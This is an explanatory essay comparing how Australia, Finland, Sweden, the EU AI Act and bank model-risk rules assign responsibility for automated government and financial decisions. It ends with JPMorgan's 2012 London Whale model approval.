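Each Australian act that permits automated decisions has its own provisions. In July 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful debt recovery scheme, recommended reform of the law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation, held from November 2024 to January 2025, on a consistent framework. In its November 2025 note, OPC wrote that the department was developing standard provisions that an individual act could switch on. The March 2026 note does not mention them.

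In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework, led by the Attorney-General (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney MP followed on 7 September with a private member's bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require agencies to be open about automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and give people a right to fast review. She noted that Australia still had no legislated framework.

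In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, only four disclosed that they used it, and none published a policy on how they used it. An office-holder may therefore be legally responsible for a decision without the people it affects knowing that a computer made it.

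### How Finland divides responsibility

*Just accountability structures* (Hirvonen, 2023) explains that section 118 of Finland's constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. A person harmed by an unlawful act can ask for damages and for the official to be punished. If software makes the decision, it may be unclear which official acted. In its proposal, published by the Eduskunta (Finland's parliament), the government presented the new rules on documentation, quality control and deployment partly as a way to allocate this responsibility.

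The rules took effect on 1 May 2023. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that, under the Administrative Procedure Act, software can decide a case only if the case needs no individual consideration or an official has already settled the matters that do. For example, an official might judge whether a medical certificate proves that a claimant cannot work, and software would then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. People must be able to ask the authority for a free review, and the authority must tell them in the decision that it was automated.

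The second part of the reform, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), amends the act on information management in public administration. It defines the rules a system follows as ones that a human has drawn up in advance. This appears to exclude systems that learn their own decision rules. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, states that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

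An authority must write down its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person and gives reasons. A named approver must check that each document's content is lawful and date the approval. Before launch, the authority must verify that the procedure matches the documents. The act does not expressly require testing, but a mismatch would be hard to find without it. The authority must also take suitable technical measures to keep the data accurate and up to date.

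After these checks, the authority makes a deployment decision, which formally brings the procedure into use. The decision must include reasons, a list of the supporting documents, the decision-maker's name and a contact, and the authority must publish it online. A change that affects whether the procedure still meets the legal conditions requires a new decision.

The authority names one person responsible for quality assurance before launch and one for monitoring and errors afterwards, though the act does not require them to be different people. If someone finds an error that could affect results, the authority must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction. For at least five years, it must also be able to show which rules determined the outcome of an individual case and at which stages a human took part. The authority's employees who carry out these duties are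 subject to the criminal law on officials' misconduct, except for the penalty of removal from office.

Finland thus makes officials responsible for tasks they have performed. The official who approves the rules is responsible for checking that they are lawful, and the person in charge of monitoring is responsible for watching the results. This is closer to Bovens's idea of judging each official on their own contribution than the Australian model, which makes a secretary the legal author of a decision they have never seen.

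### Who signed two Finnish decisions

PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025) is a deployment decision for automatically imposing a fee on companies that have not registered a postal or visiting address. PRH first sends the company a letter asking it to register one. If the company neither responds nor registers an address, software imposes the fee. If the company sends an explanation that needs examination, an official takes over. The procedure excludes sole traders because some have legally protected addresses, which an official has to check.

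Marko Peltonen, head of the legal unit, presented the decision for approval, and Lalli Knuutila, a director, approved it. The decision and Peltonen's electronic signature are both dated 24 January 2025. Knuutila's electronic signature is dated 27 January, the day the procedure went into use. The late signature probably did not affect any company, since the software could impose a fee only after the company had received a letter and failed to respond. But an approver who signs on launch day has little time to send the project back.

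The signatories accepted that the procedure met the legal conditions and that PRH had prepared the required documents, including the processing rules, the division of tasks, the quality controls and an assessment of security risks. The decision contains no estimate of how many fees will be wrongly imposed. It also contains no explanation of how the first letter reaches a company that has no registered address, which matters because the software treats a failure to reply as grounds for the fee.

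A company charged the fee will not find an official's name on the fee decision. Finnish administrative decisions normally name someone who can provide more information, but automated ones need not. The company can follow the fee decision's reference to the deployment decision, which names Knuutila and Peltonen. It cannot appeal against the deployment decision, which PRH classes as an internal administrative order. It has to ask for a review of its own fee, even if its complaint is about a rule that affects hundreds of companies.

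Traficom's *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* concerns a tax that individuals also pay. When the police, customs or border guard report that a vehicle is on the road although its owner has officially taken it out of use, software opens a case and sends the owner a request for an explanation. If the owner does not reply and the register has not changed, the software charges five times the annual vehicle tax, with a minimum of €1,000. If the owner sends any reply, the case goes to an official. As with automatic tax penalties in the United States, people who do not reply get no human review at this stage.

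Mikko Helminen, a head of department, and Marjut Mustonen, an expert, signed this decision on 23 October 2024. The software had been in use since May 2017. Authorities had 18 months from the start of the new law to approve their existing systems, and the two officials signed about a week before the deadline. Refusing by then would have meant stopping a procedure that had collected money for seven years. However carefully they checked it, they were under more pressure to approve it than they would have been before the first tax bill.

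### Sweden's single clause

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several jointly, or automatically. This makes automation an ordinary way for an authority to decide, so a court does not need to look for an official's mental process behind each result.

The Swedish clause does not restrict automation to cases without individual judgment, require a deployment decision, or name anyone as responsible for the system. Authorities must still follow data protection law and the act's other rules, but each must decide for itself which decisions are suitable for software and who should approve the software. This makes it easy to automate simple decisions that nobody disputes. It gives much less help to someone trying to find out who accepted a faulty rule, which the Finnish documents are meant to show.

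### Discretion and fixed rules

A decision may be unsuitable for automation even if the law makes the automated decision valid. When a statute gives an official discretion, the official must consider the merits of each case. The official may follow a general policy but must be willing to depart from it when circumstances require. Applying a policy rigidly is called fettering the discretion, and a court can set aside the resulting decision. Software that applies the same criteria to every case closely resembles an official who applies a policy rigidly.

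OPC warned agencies in November 2025 that Senate committees look for this problem in bills. Its examples of decisions that need judgment included whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. It also suggested that agencies might write procedures listing circumstances in which the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" about a matter. The March 2026 version kept the warning but dropped this suggestion.

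The suggestion is sensible for clear cases. Suppose an act lets the secretary stop a benefit if satisfied that the claimant has moved abroad. If the claimant has confirmed the move in writing, the secretary has little to consider. A missing record of a return journey is less clear, because the claimant might have emigrated or flown home through Dublin. If the agency set up the software to treat both the written confirmation and the missing record as proof, it would have replaced the secretary's judgment with a fixed rule that parliament never passed.

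From November 2025, a mandatory tool in Australia used information collected by human assessors to classify older people's aged care funding. iTnews reports that assessors could not override it, even where people whose health had worsened received a lower level of support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it. According to Kate Chaney MP, the eventual fix covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect". A law attributing the tool's decisions to a person would not have helped these people on its own, because the assessor who had met them still could not have changed the result.

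Parliament can also authorise software to exercise discretion. A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that iTnews says covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. This would address the majority's reasoning in Pintarich, because the law would treat the computer as capable of the missing mental step. It would also weaken a claim that the software unlawfully fetters an official's discretion. But criteria written for typical cases could still produce poor decisions for people with unusual needs. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

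Finland avoids much of this difficulty by keeping individual judgment out of the software. But the authority itself decides which cases need judgment, and it has an interest in finding that most are simple. PRH's fee, for example, looks simple if one assumes that a company that stays silent has ignored the law.

### What the named person can answer for

An attribution rule ensures that a claimant has a defendant to sue. The woman whose benefit stopped after her flight from Belfast could challenge the secretary's decision without finding out who chose the travel data, and the secretary could not reply that nobody had decided anything. This helps claimants who have little money and no access to the agency's records.

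The rule cannot give the secretary any knowledge of the woman's case. If the secretary of the invented agency spent 1,500 hours a year only on its 1,000,000 claims, each would get 5.4 seconds. The secretary can explain why the agency trusted travel records and what it checked before launch, but to explain why this woman lost her money, the agency has to reconstruct the decision from its files. At that point, a record of which rules decided her case, as Finland requires, would be more useful to her than the secretary's name.

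Australian acts nominate a person by position, so responsibility passes to whoever holds the post next. The law may therefore treat a new secretary as having made the decisions of a system that a predecessor approved. This is reasonable if the new secretary can inspect the system and switch it off. Blaming the new secretary for the original approval is less reasonable, so the record of that approval should name the individual as well as the office.

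An attribution rule might not have helped Pintarich. Such a rule covers decisions that a computer makes under an authorised arrangement. The tax office could have argued that its template only produced letters and that the decision was still Celantano's to make, and Celantano had not made one. Cases in which a person and a program each do part of the work can fall outside the rule, even though an applicant cannot tell which did what.

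### Punishment and learning from mistakes

Finland's approach places more weight on individuals, and Hirvonen questions whether threatening them with punishment makes automated decisions safer. She wrote about the draft law, whose main principles survived in the final act. She draws on research into accidents in transport and medicine. Failures in complex systems usually have several causes, but a prosecution tends to single out one person. Staff who fear blame also become less willing to report errors and near misses, so the organisation loses chances to correct them. In a study of British railways, front-line staff were reluctant to report incidents directly to their superiors and almost unanimously wanted to keep a confidential reporting system.

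Aviation has tried to solve this with a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without being punished for ordinary ones. A 2014 EU regulation protects people who report safety problems, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. Such protection might matter for automated decisions too. Under the Finnish duty to document errors, an employee who finds that a rule has wrongly taxed thousands of people has to record the fault and its effects, and that record may be evidence against the employee or a colleague.

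The rule-of-law reply is that officials exercise public power over people who cannot choose another provider. Holding officials to account is part of what makes that power legitimate, so the state cannot give up accountability merely because that might improve reporting. Hirvonen largely accepts this. She argues that individual officials should keep reasonable responsibility for their work, and that clear duties also protect them from unfair blame. She sees no real conflict as long as only more serious failures lead to criminal liability, and suggests that the legislature could adjust the threshold for liability if necessary.

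The evidence for Hirvonen's concern comes mainly from fields other than public administration, so it is uncertain how strongly Finnish officials would react to the threat of personal liability. She also expects that this liability may remain mostly symbolic, because prosecutors would struggle to prove which of many contributors caused the harm. Officials would then be somewhat less afraid, but the law would also lose much of its deterrent effect. A law could reduce the problem by treating an official who promptly reports a faulty rule differently from one who knows about it and lets the system keep running.

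## Certifying a product and verifying its results under the EU AI Act

A law that attributes a computer's decision to a secretary leaves out the company that built the software. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, borrows its method from product safety law. The maker of a high-risk system must show that the system meets certain requirements before anyone uses it, and the body that uses it has separate duties.

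Suppose the invented agency buys its software from a company. The product is a model trained on past cases. It uses travel records and other data to estimate how likely it is that a claimant has moved abroad, and it recommends stopping payment when that likelihood is high.

### Provider and deployer

Under the Act's definitions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the company is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The agency is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. An agency that builds a tool itself, or commissions one and runs it under its own name, is both provider and deployer.

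Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so software that carries out rules written by people, such as the Finnish fee procedure, generally falls outside it. The agency could stop many of the same payments with a fixed rule about missing return journeys, and the duties below would not apply.

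The company and the agency may also answer to different regulators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising the company if the company built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model. A national authority still supervises the agency. After a wave of wrongful stops, one regulator might examine the product while the other examined how the agency had used it.

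### How the company certifies its tool

Before selling the tool, the company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The Act has two main procedures. Under internal control, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company itself verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as documented. Under Annex VII, the examiner is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It can demand further tests or run its own, and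 it can refuse a certificate.

The rules on who takes which route are in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, including benefits, education, employment, policing and migration | Internal control |
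| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the law on that product |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supports a particular EU law. Regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Where no such standard exists, a company selling facial recognition must have an outside body assess its system. The company selling the benefits tool still assesses its own system, without an agreed benchmark for how accurate the tool must be.

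The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to benefits tools without new legislation. It must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess these tools. They would currently have to build that capacity, because biometric uses are the only Annex III uses on the Omnibus list of notified-body specialisms.

Internal control is defensible because the company knows its model better than any outsider, and a regulator can later demand the documents and impose a fine. But the regulator would check only after the tool is in use, and probably only if somebody complains.

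A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. Some changes in how an agency works would not count either. If the agency stopped checking payroll records before acting on the tool's output, as HMRC did after its pilot, the tool itself would not change, and the company might have nothing to reassess unless its instructions called for that check.

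### What the declaration asserts

Once the tool has passed, the company draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, the declaration identifies the system and its provider, and states that the system conforms to the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". Someone signs on the company's behalf and gives their name and function. The Act does not require the signatory to hold a particular rank or to have read the test results.

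Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, a provider that draws up the declaration of conformity assumes responsibility for meeting the requirements. That responsibility belongs to the company, whereas in Finland the officials who check and approve an automated procedure are personally subject to the law on misconduct in office.

The declaration also covers only the tool as designed for its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company could truthfully declare that a tool for "identifying benefit claimants who may have moved abroad" conforms to the Act without knowing that this agency's travel data omits journeys home through Dublin.

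### What the agency has to do

Article 26 requires the agency to follow the company's instructions, monitor the tool and suspend its use if it presents a risk. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell claimants that it uses the tool in decisions about them.

The agency must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard its output and stop it, but the Act does not require them to approve each decision to stop a payment. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the main obstacle for an agency that let the tool stop payments on its own.

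There is no settled way to test whether human oversight works. Standards and thresholds can establish whether a system is secure, accurate and well documented, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) objects that the GDPR and the AI Act require human overseers but neglect the quality of their work. She wants impact assessments to examine the reviewers as well as the software. Reviewers miss many planted errors in experiments, and her proposal would give an agency evidence about its own reviewers that it otherwise lacks.

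The Omnibus has since weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 keeps its stricter wording on overseers' competence.

Before first using the tool, a public agency must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how the agency will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups the tool is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It also sets out arrangements for oversight and complaints. The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but does not have to wait for approval.

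The assessment required by Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to system-level approval by the body that makes the decisions. It is weaker than the Canadian rule that a deputy head must approve a high-impact system, because no named official has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. In similar cases, the agency can also rely on an earlier assessment or on the company's. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office will provide a questionnaire, and the agency may reuse parts of its data protection assessment. That saves work, but a data protection assessment is about the handling of personal data and may contain little about families who wrongly lose their income.

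Under Article 86, a claimant can demand an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the agency's decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the tool's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the claimant's view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman who came home through Dublin could learn that the agency had relied on a missing return journey, and then send her boarding pass, but she would not learn how many other claimants had lost money for the same reason.

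### Two people for one face

The Act requires humans to verify individual results in one field, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a railway station, in a country where other law allows it, uses cameras to compare passengers with photographs of people the operator has banned. At least two employees would each have to confirm a match before anyone turned a passenger away.

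The requirement is one of the provider's design duties, so the provider must build or specify measures to ensure that the two checks take place. The provider's declaration of conformity therefore covers the arrangements for approving individual results, unlike the declaration for a benefits tool.

The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, or to identification that is not remote. The European Commission's example of non-remote identification is a facial recognition system at a stadium entrance, where visitors actively step in front of the camera.

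A more troubling exception allows EU or national lawmakers to remove the second verifier in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. Other protections remain. For example, police who run a face from a recording through a database may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match.

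The legislature adopted the rule because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The two verifiers may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

### Why the Act has no such rule for benefits

A wrongly stopped benefit can also have significant consequences, since a family may be unable to pay its rent. The recital does not explain why the Act requires two people to verify a biometric identification but nobody to verify a decision to stop a benefit.

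Cost is a poor explanation if the rule covers only adverse decisions. At 15 minutes per review, the hypothetical agency would need about nine full-time reviewers instead of five to have two people separately examine each of its 28,000 proposed stops.

The benefit could be considerable. Suppose each reviewer objects to 44% of wrongful stops and 10% of justified ones, as the experts did with planted errors in the teaching videos. A stop goes ahead only if both reviewers confirm it. If they judge independently, the share of wrongful stops that gets through is:

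*(1 − 0.44)² = 0.31*

About 5,960 of the 19,000 wrongful stops would go ahead, compared with 10,640 under a single reviewer. The agency would also block about 1,710 of its 9,000 justified stops, up from 900.

Those figures assume that the two reviewers make errors independently, which is more plausible for face matches than for benefit decisions. Two people checking a match can each compare the photographs, and one may notice a scar or an ear shape that the other missed. The same missing journey would mislead both officials reviewing the Belfast file, so the second signature might add almost nothing unless one of them looked for evidence elsewhere.

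Speed is another partial justification. Staff may act on a face match within minutes, before the person can object, whereas an agency can write to a claimant and wait for a reply. That argument holds only if payments continue during the wait, which they did not at HMRC until it redesigned the process.

### What neither signature covers

The company's declaration covers the tool's design, and the agency's officials make decisions about individual people. Neither the company nor the officials have to certify that the tool makes an acceptable number of mistakes among this agency's claimants. That number can be very different from the number in the company's tests, even if the tool behaves exactly as it did in them.

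Suppose the company tested the tool on 10,000 past claims, half of them ineligible, and it caught 90% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the eligible ones. It has the same error rates at the agency, where only 1% of claims are ineligible.

| | Company's test | Agency's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ineligible claims | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Payments rightly stopped | 4,500 | 9,000 |
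| Payments wrongly stopped | 96 | 19,000 |
| Share of all claims decided correctly | 94% | 98% |
| Share of stops that are wrong | 2% | 68% |

The company could honestly report that the tool was 94% accurate, and the agency could find it even more accurate in practice, but neither figure would show that most of the agency's stops were wrong.

The Act's text offers a serious reply to this criticism, because it requires the company and the agency each to produce information that the other needs. Article 9 requires the company to test the tool against thresholds suited to its purpose and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 10, the company's data must reflect the setting where customers will use the tool, as far as the intended purpose requires. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The agency must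 then check its input data, assess the risks to the people affected and monitor the results. If the agency changes the tool's purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk, or substantially modifies a high-risk tool, it takes on the provider's duties.

The reply works best for a tool built for one agency, because the company can specify that agency's claimants as the intended population and test the tool on their records. An agency that builds its own tool has both sets of duties, so it cannot blame a supplier for the choice of test cases.

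The case for approving systems rather than individual decisions is less convincing when a company sells the same product to many agencies. The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although it earns money from the sale and loses none when a family's payment stops. The agency has to identify risks, but no provision requires any of its officials to state and defend a tolerated error rate. The agency can also leave unequal treatment unexamined. The Omnibus allows deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, but expressly does not require them to.

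An agency could close much of this gap through its contract by requiring a trial on a random sample of its own claims. Officials would determine the right answer for each claim, and a senior official would have to approve the resulting error rates before launch. The Act permits all of this but does not require it.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The requirements for Annex III systems, including benefits tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the two-person rule and the duties of providers and deployers under Articles 26 and 27. The requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

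The articles on conformity assessment, the declaration and the right to an explanation kept their date of 2 August 2026 under the Omnibus, but they have little practical effect yet. The requirements that a company would assess and declare do not apply until December 2027. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly, and the exemption as worded extends to the right to an explanation.

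For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. According to the Omnibus recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design under the exemption. An agency could therefore buy a benefits tool in 2029 that nobody had assessed under the Act, and use it for more than a year before the requirements applied.

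The legislators attributed the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They called on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time" but set no overall deadline. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after they are sold by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on benefits tools begin. It must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties, taking particular account of local public authorities.

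The *Human oversight guideline*, published by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), already offers national guidance on Article 14. A company can use it to design oversight for a benefits tool, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

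## How banks approve models they use for many decisions

Before a large bank relies on a model, even one it has bought, bank supervisors generally expect people who did not build the model to check that it suits the bank's purpose. The EU AI Act is less demanding, since it lets a company certify a benefits tool without testing it on the agency's own claimants.

A model in this sense uses statistical or economic theory to turn data into an estimate. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay. A capital model estimates how much of its own money a bank needs to absorb losses.

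Banks approve models because nobody can check a probability against a single case. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. If one of them defaults, the model may still be right, since it predicted about 200 defaults. If 300 default, either the model understated the risk or the economy has changed since the bank built it.

### The rules in force

The best-known rules on the subject were in SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the US Federal Reserve. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced them with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

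In the United Kingdom, the main text is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models, and it covers all the models those banks use. The authority had revised it by August 2026, according to a notice on its rulebook page, but the details here come from the 2023 version.

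Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank's board or a board committee, and its senior management, must approve the material aspects of its credit-rating system. The bank also needs its supervisor's permission before it uses the system to calculate its capital requirements, and again before it makes a material change. Supervisors must review these permissions at least every three years and can withdraw them.

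Outside permission makes sense because banks save money when a capital model is optimistic. Suppose a bank holds €10 billion of home loans and expects to lose 20% of a loan when a borrower defaults. Under the EU formula, it needs about €313 million of capital if its model puts the yearly chance of default at 2%, and about €200 million at 1%. (EU law separately limits how much a bank can save in total by using its own models.)

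The regulation also requires approval of some individual outputs. For loans to companies, someone who does not benefit from the lending must complete or approve each borrower's rating. Banks can assign household loans to groups with similar risks without this check. An error in one large company's rating can cost a bank a lot, while a bank has enough household loans to judge the model by its results.

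### From inventory to withdrawal

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide personal loan applications. It first adds the model to an inventory of its models. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the inventory to include models under development and those no longer in use, and to show how models depend on one another. If a credit bureau changes how it records missed payments, the bank can use the inventory to find every model the change affects.

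The bank next gives the model a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly the bank will check it. Under the American guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it, so a model that decides half the bank's lending stays important however good the bank's safeguards are. Under Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, a department can move a system to a lower level by claiming enough safeguards.

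The developers write down the model's purpose, data, assumptions and limits. The purpose matters because a model that works well in one setting can fail in another. For example, a model built from the records of existing customers may misjudge recent immigrants who have never borrowed in the country. The developers also test the model on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it, and on data from a later period.

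Validators, who should have no part in developing the model and no stake in whether the bank approves it, then question the design, check that the software implements it correctly and compare the model's predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to validate models they buy, even though the seller may withhold the code. The bank can still test the model on data from its own past customers.

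Under the American guidance, validators should provide "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Much of this resembles meaningful review of an individual decision, but the reviewer's power extends to the model itself. An expert has not provided effective challenge if the developers can ignore a critical report. Canada's peer reviewers are in roughly that position, because a department need not follow their advice.

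A committee with members from lending, risk and finance often decides whether to approve a model. It can reject the model or attach conditions. For example, it might allow a lending model only for loans under £15,000 to people with two years of credit history, and give the developers six months to improve the income data. Under SS1/23, whoever approves a model should make sure the developers carry out the validators' recommendations.

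Banks sometimes use a model before validation is complete. The American guidance allows this in cases such as an urgent business need, provided the bank tells the people involved about the model's limits and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The exception is practical but easy to abuse, because the people who say a model is urgent are usually the ones who want it approved.

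Once the model is running, staff compare its predictions with actual defaults. If 300 borrowers default instead of the predicted 200, the bank can raise all the model's estimates by half while it looks for the cause. Such adjustments can keep a poor model in use for years, so SS1/23 calls for independent review of them.

When a model changes significantly or its results drift, the bank validates it again. The 2011 American guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the 2026 text leaves the timing to the bank. If the model no longer works, the bank can rebuild or withdraw it.

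### What the American rules say about AI

The 2026 guidance covers AI that makes statistical estimates, such as a machine-learning model that produces credit scores. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators called both too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

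Banks welcomed the exclusion of newer AI. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the president of the American Bankers Association said the old guidance had created uncertainty and held back innovation. Even with the exclusion, by June examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk work, and were relying partly on model risk management to judge it, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

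The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November by giving its examiners a framework for AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers.

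Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, under the framework, validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier changes it. For example, a committee that approved a supplier's model in March may have no evidence about the version running in June. But the framework creates no new duties for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it.

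### Committees and the named senior manager

A committee can catch more faults than one person, because a lender and a statistician notice different things. It can also leave nobody feeling responsible. The lender may assume the statistician has checked the data, while the statistician assumes the lender knows which customers the model will be used for. If the minutes record only that "the committee approved the model", nobody can later tell who accepted which risk.

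SS1/23 addresses this by giving individuals separate duties. Each model usually has an owner, who is accountable for its development, implementation and use. The board appoints a senior manager to answer for the bank's whole system for managing model risk, and the bank records this duty in the manager's statement of responsibilities. The committee can still advise or decide, but it does not replace the owner or the senior manager.

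British regulators can also penalise the senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many had then been unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main IT supplier properly. The case concerned an IT platform, not a model, but it shows that regulators can penalise a manager for how they prepared a launch even if they wrote none of the software.

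"Reasonable steps" is a fairer test than blaming the manager for every error, but a manager who set up good procedures can pass it even if one bad model was approved. The model's owner then has to explain what happened, and may be too junior to be subject to the regulator's rules for senior managers.

Under this regime, British regulators must currently approve people in the most senior roles before they start, as the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. In October 2026 they proposed loosening this rule so that, for some roles, banks would only have to notify them of an appointment, not seek approval first. These roles include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). The people who hold them would still be senior managers. The consultation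 runs until 22 January 2027.

Senior figures in financial regulation seem to trust this kind of responsibility more than human review of individual outputs. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

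### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that roughly halved its estimate of the risk from a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank already had an inventory of models, independent validators and a process for conditional approval. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up the position, and other traders called the London trader behind it the "London Whale". The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

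In 2013, a JPMorgan Chase management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report describing how the bank approved the model. The Senate report is titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

The model estimated value at risk, which JPMorgan defined as the loss a portfolio should exceed on about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the position pushed the whole bank's value at risk above its limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. Senior executives had heard that a new model was awaiting approval and would cut the estimate for the position by 44%.

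The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, approved the new model on 30 January. According to the Senate report, the model lowered the investment office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office comfortably within its limit, although it hadn't sold anything.

The office's staff had pressed the validators to finish quickly because of the breach. The task force found some evidence that the validators sped up as a result, and thought the validators may have been more willing to overlook flaws in how the model ran. The office's staff ran the model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. The validators knew this and approved the model with a plan to automate the process. The office never finished automating it, and the validators did not make sure it did.

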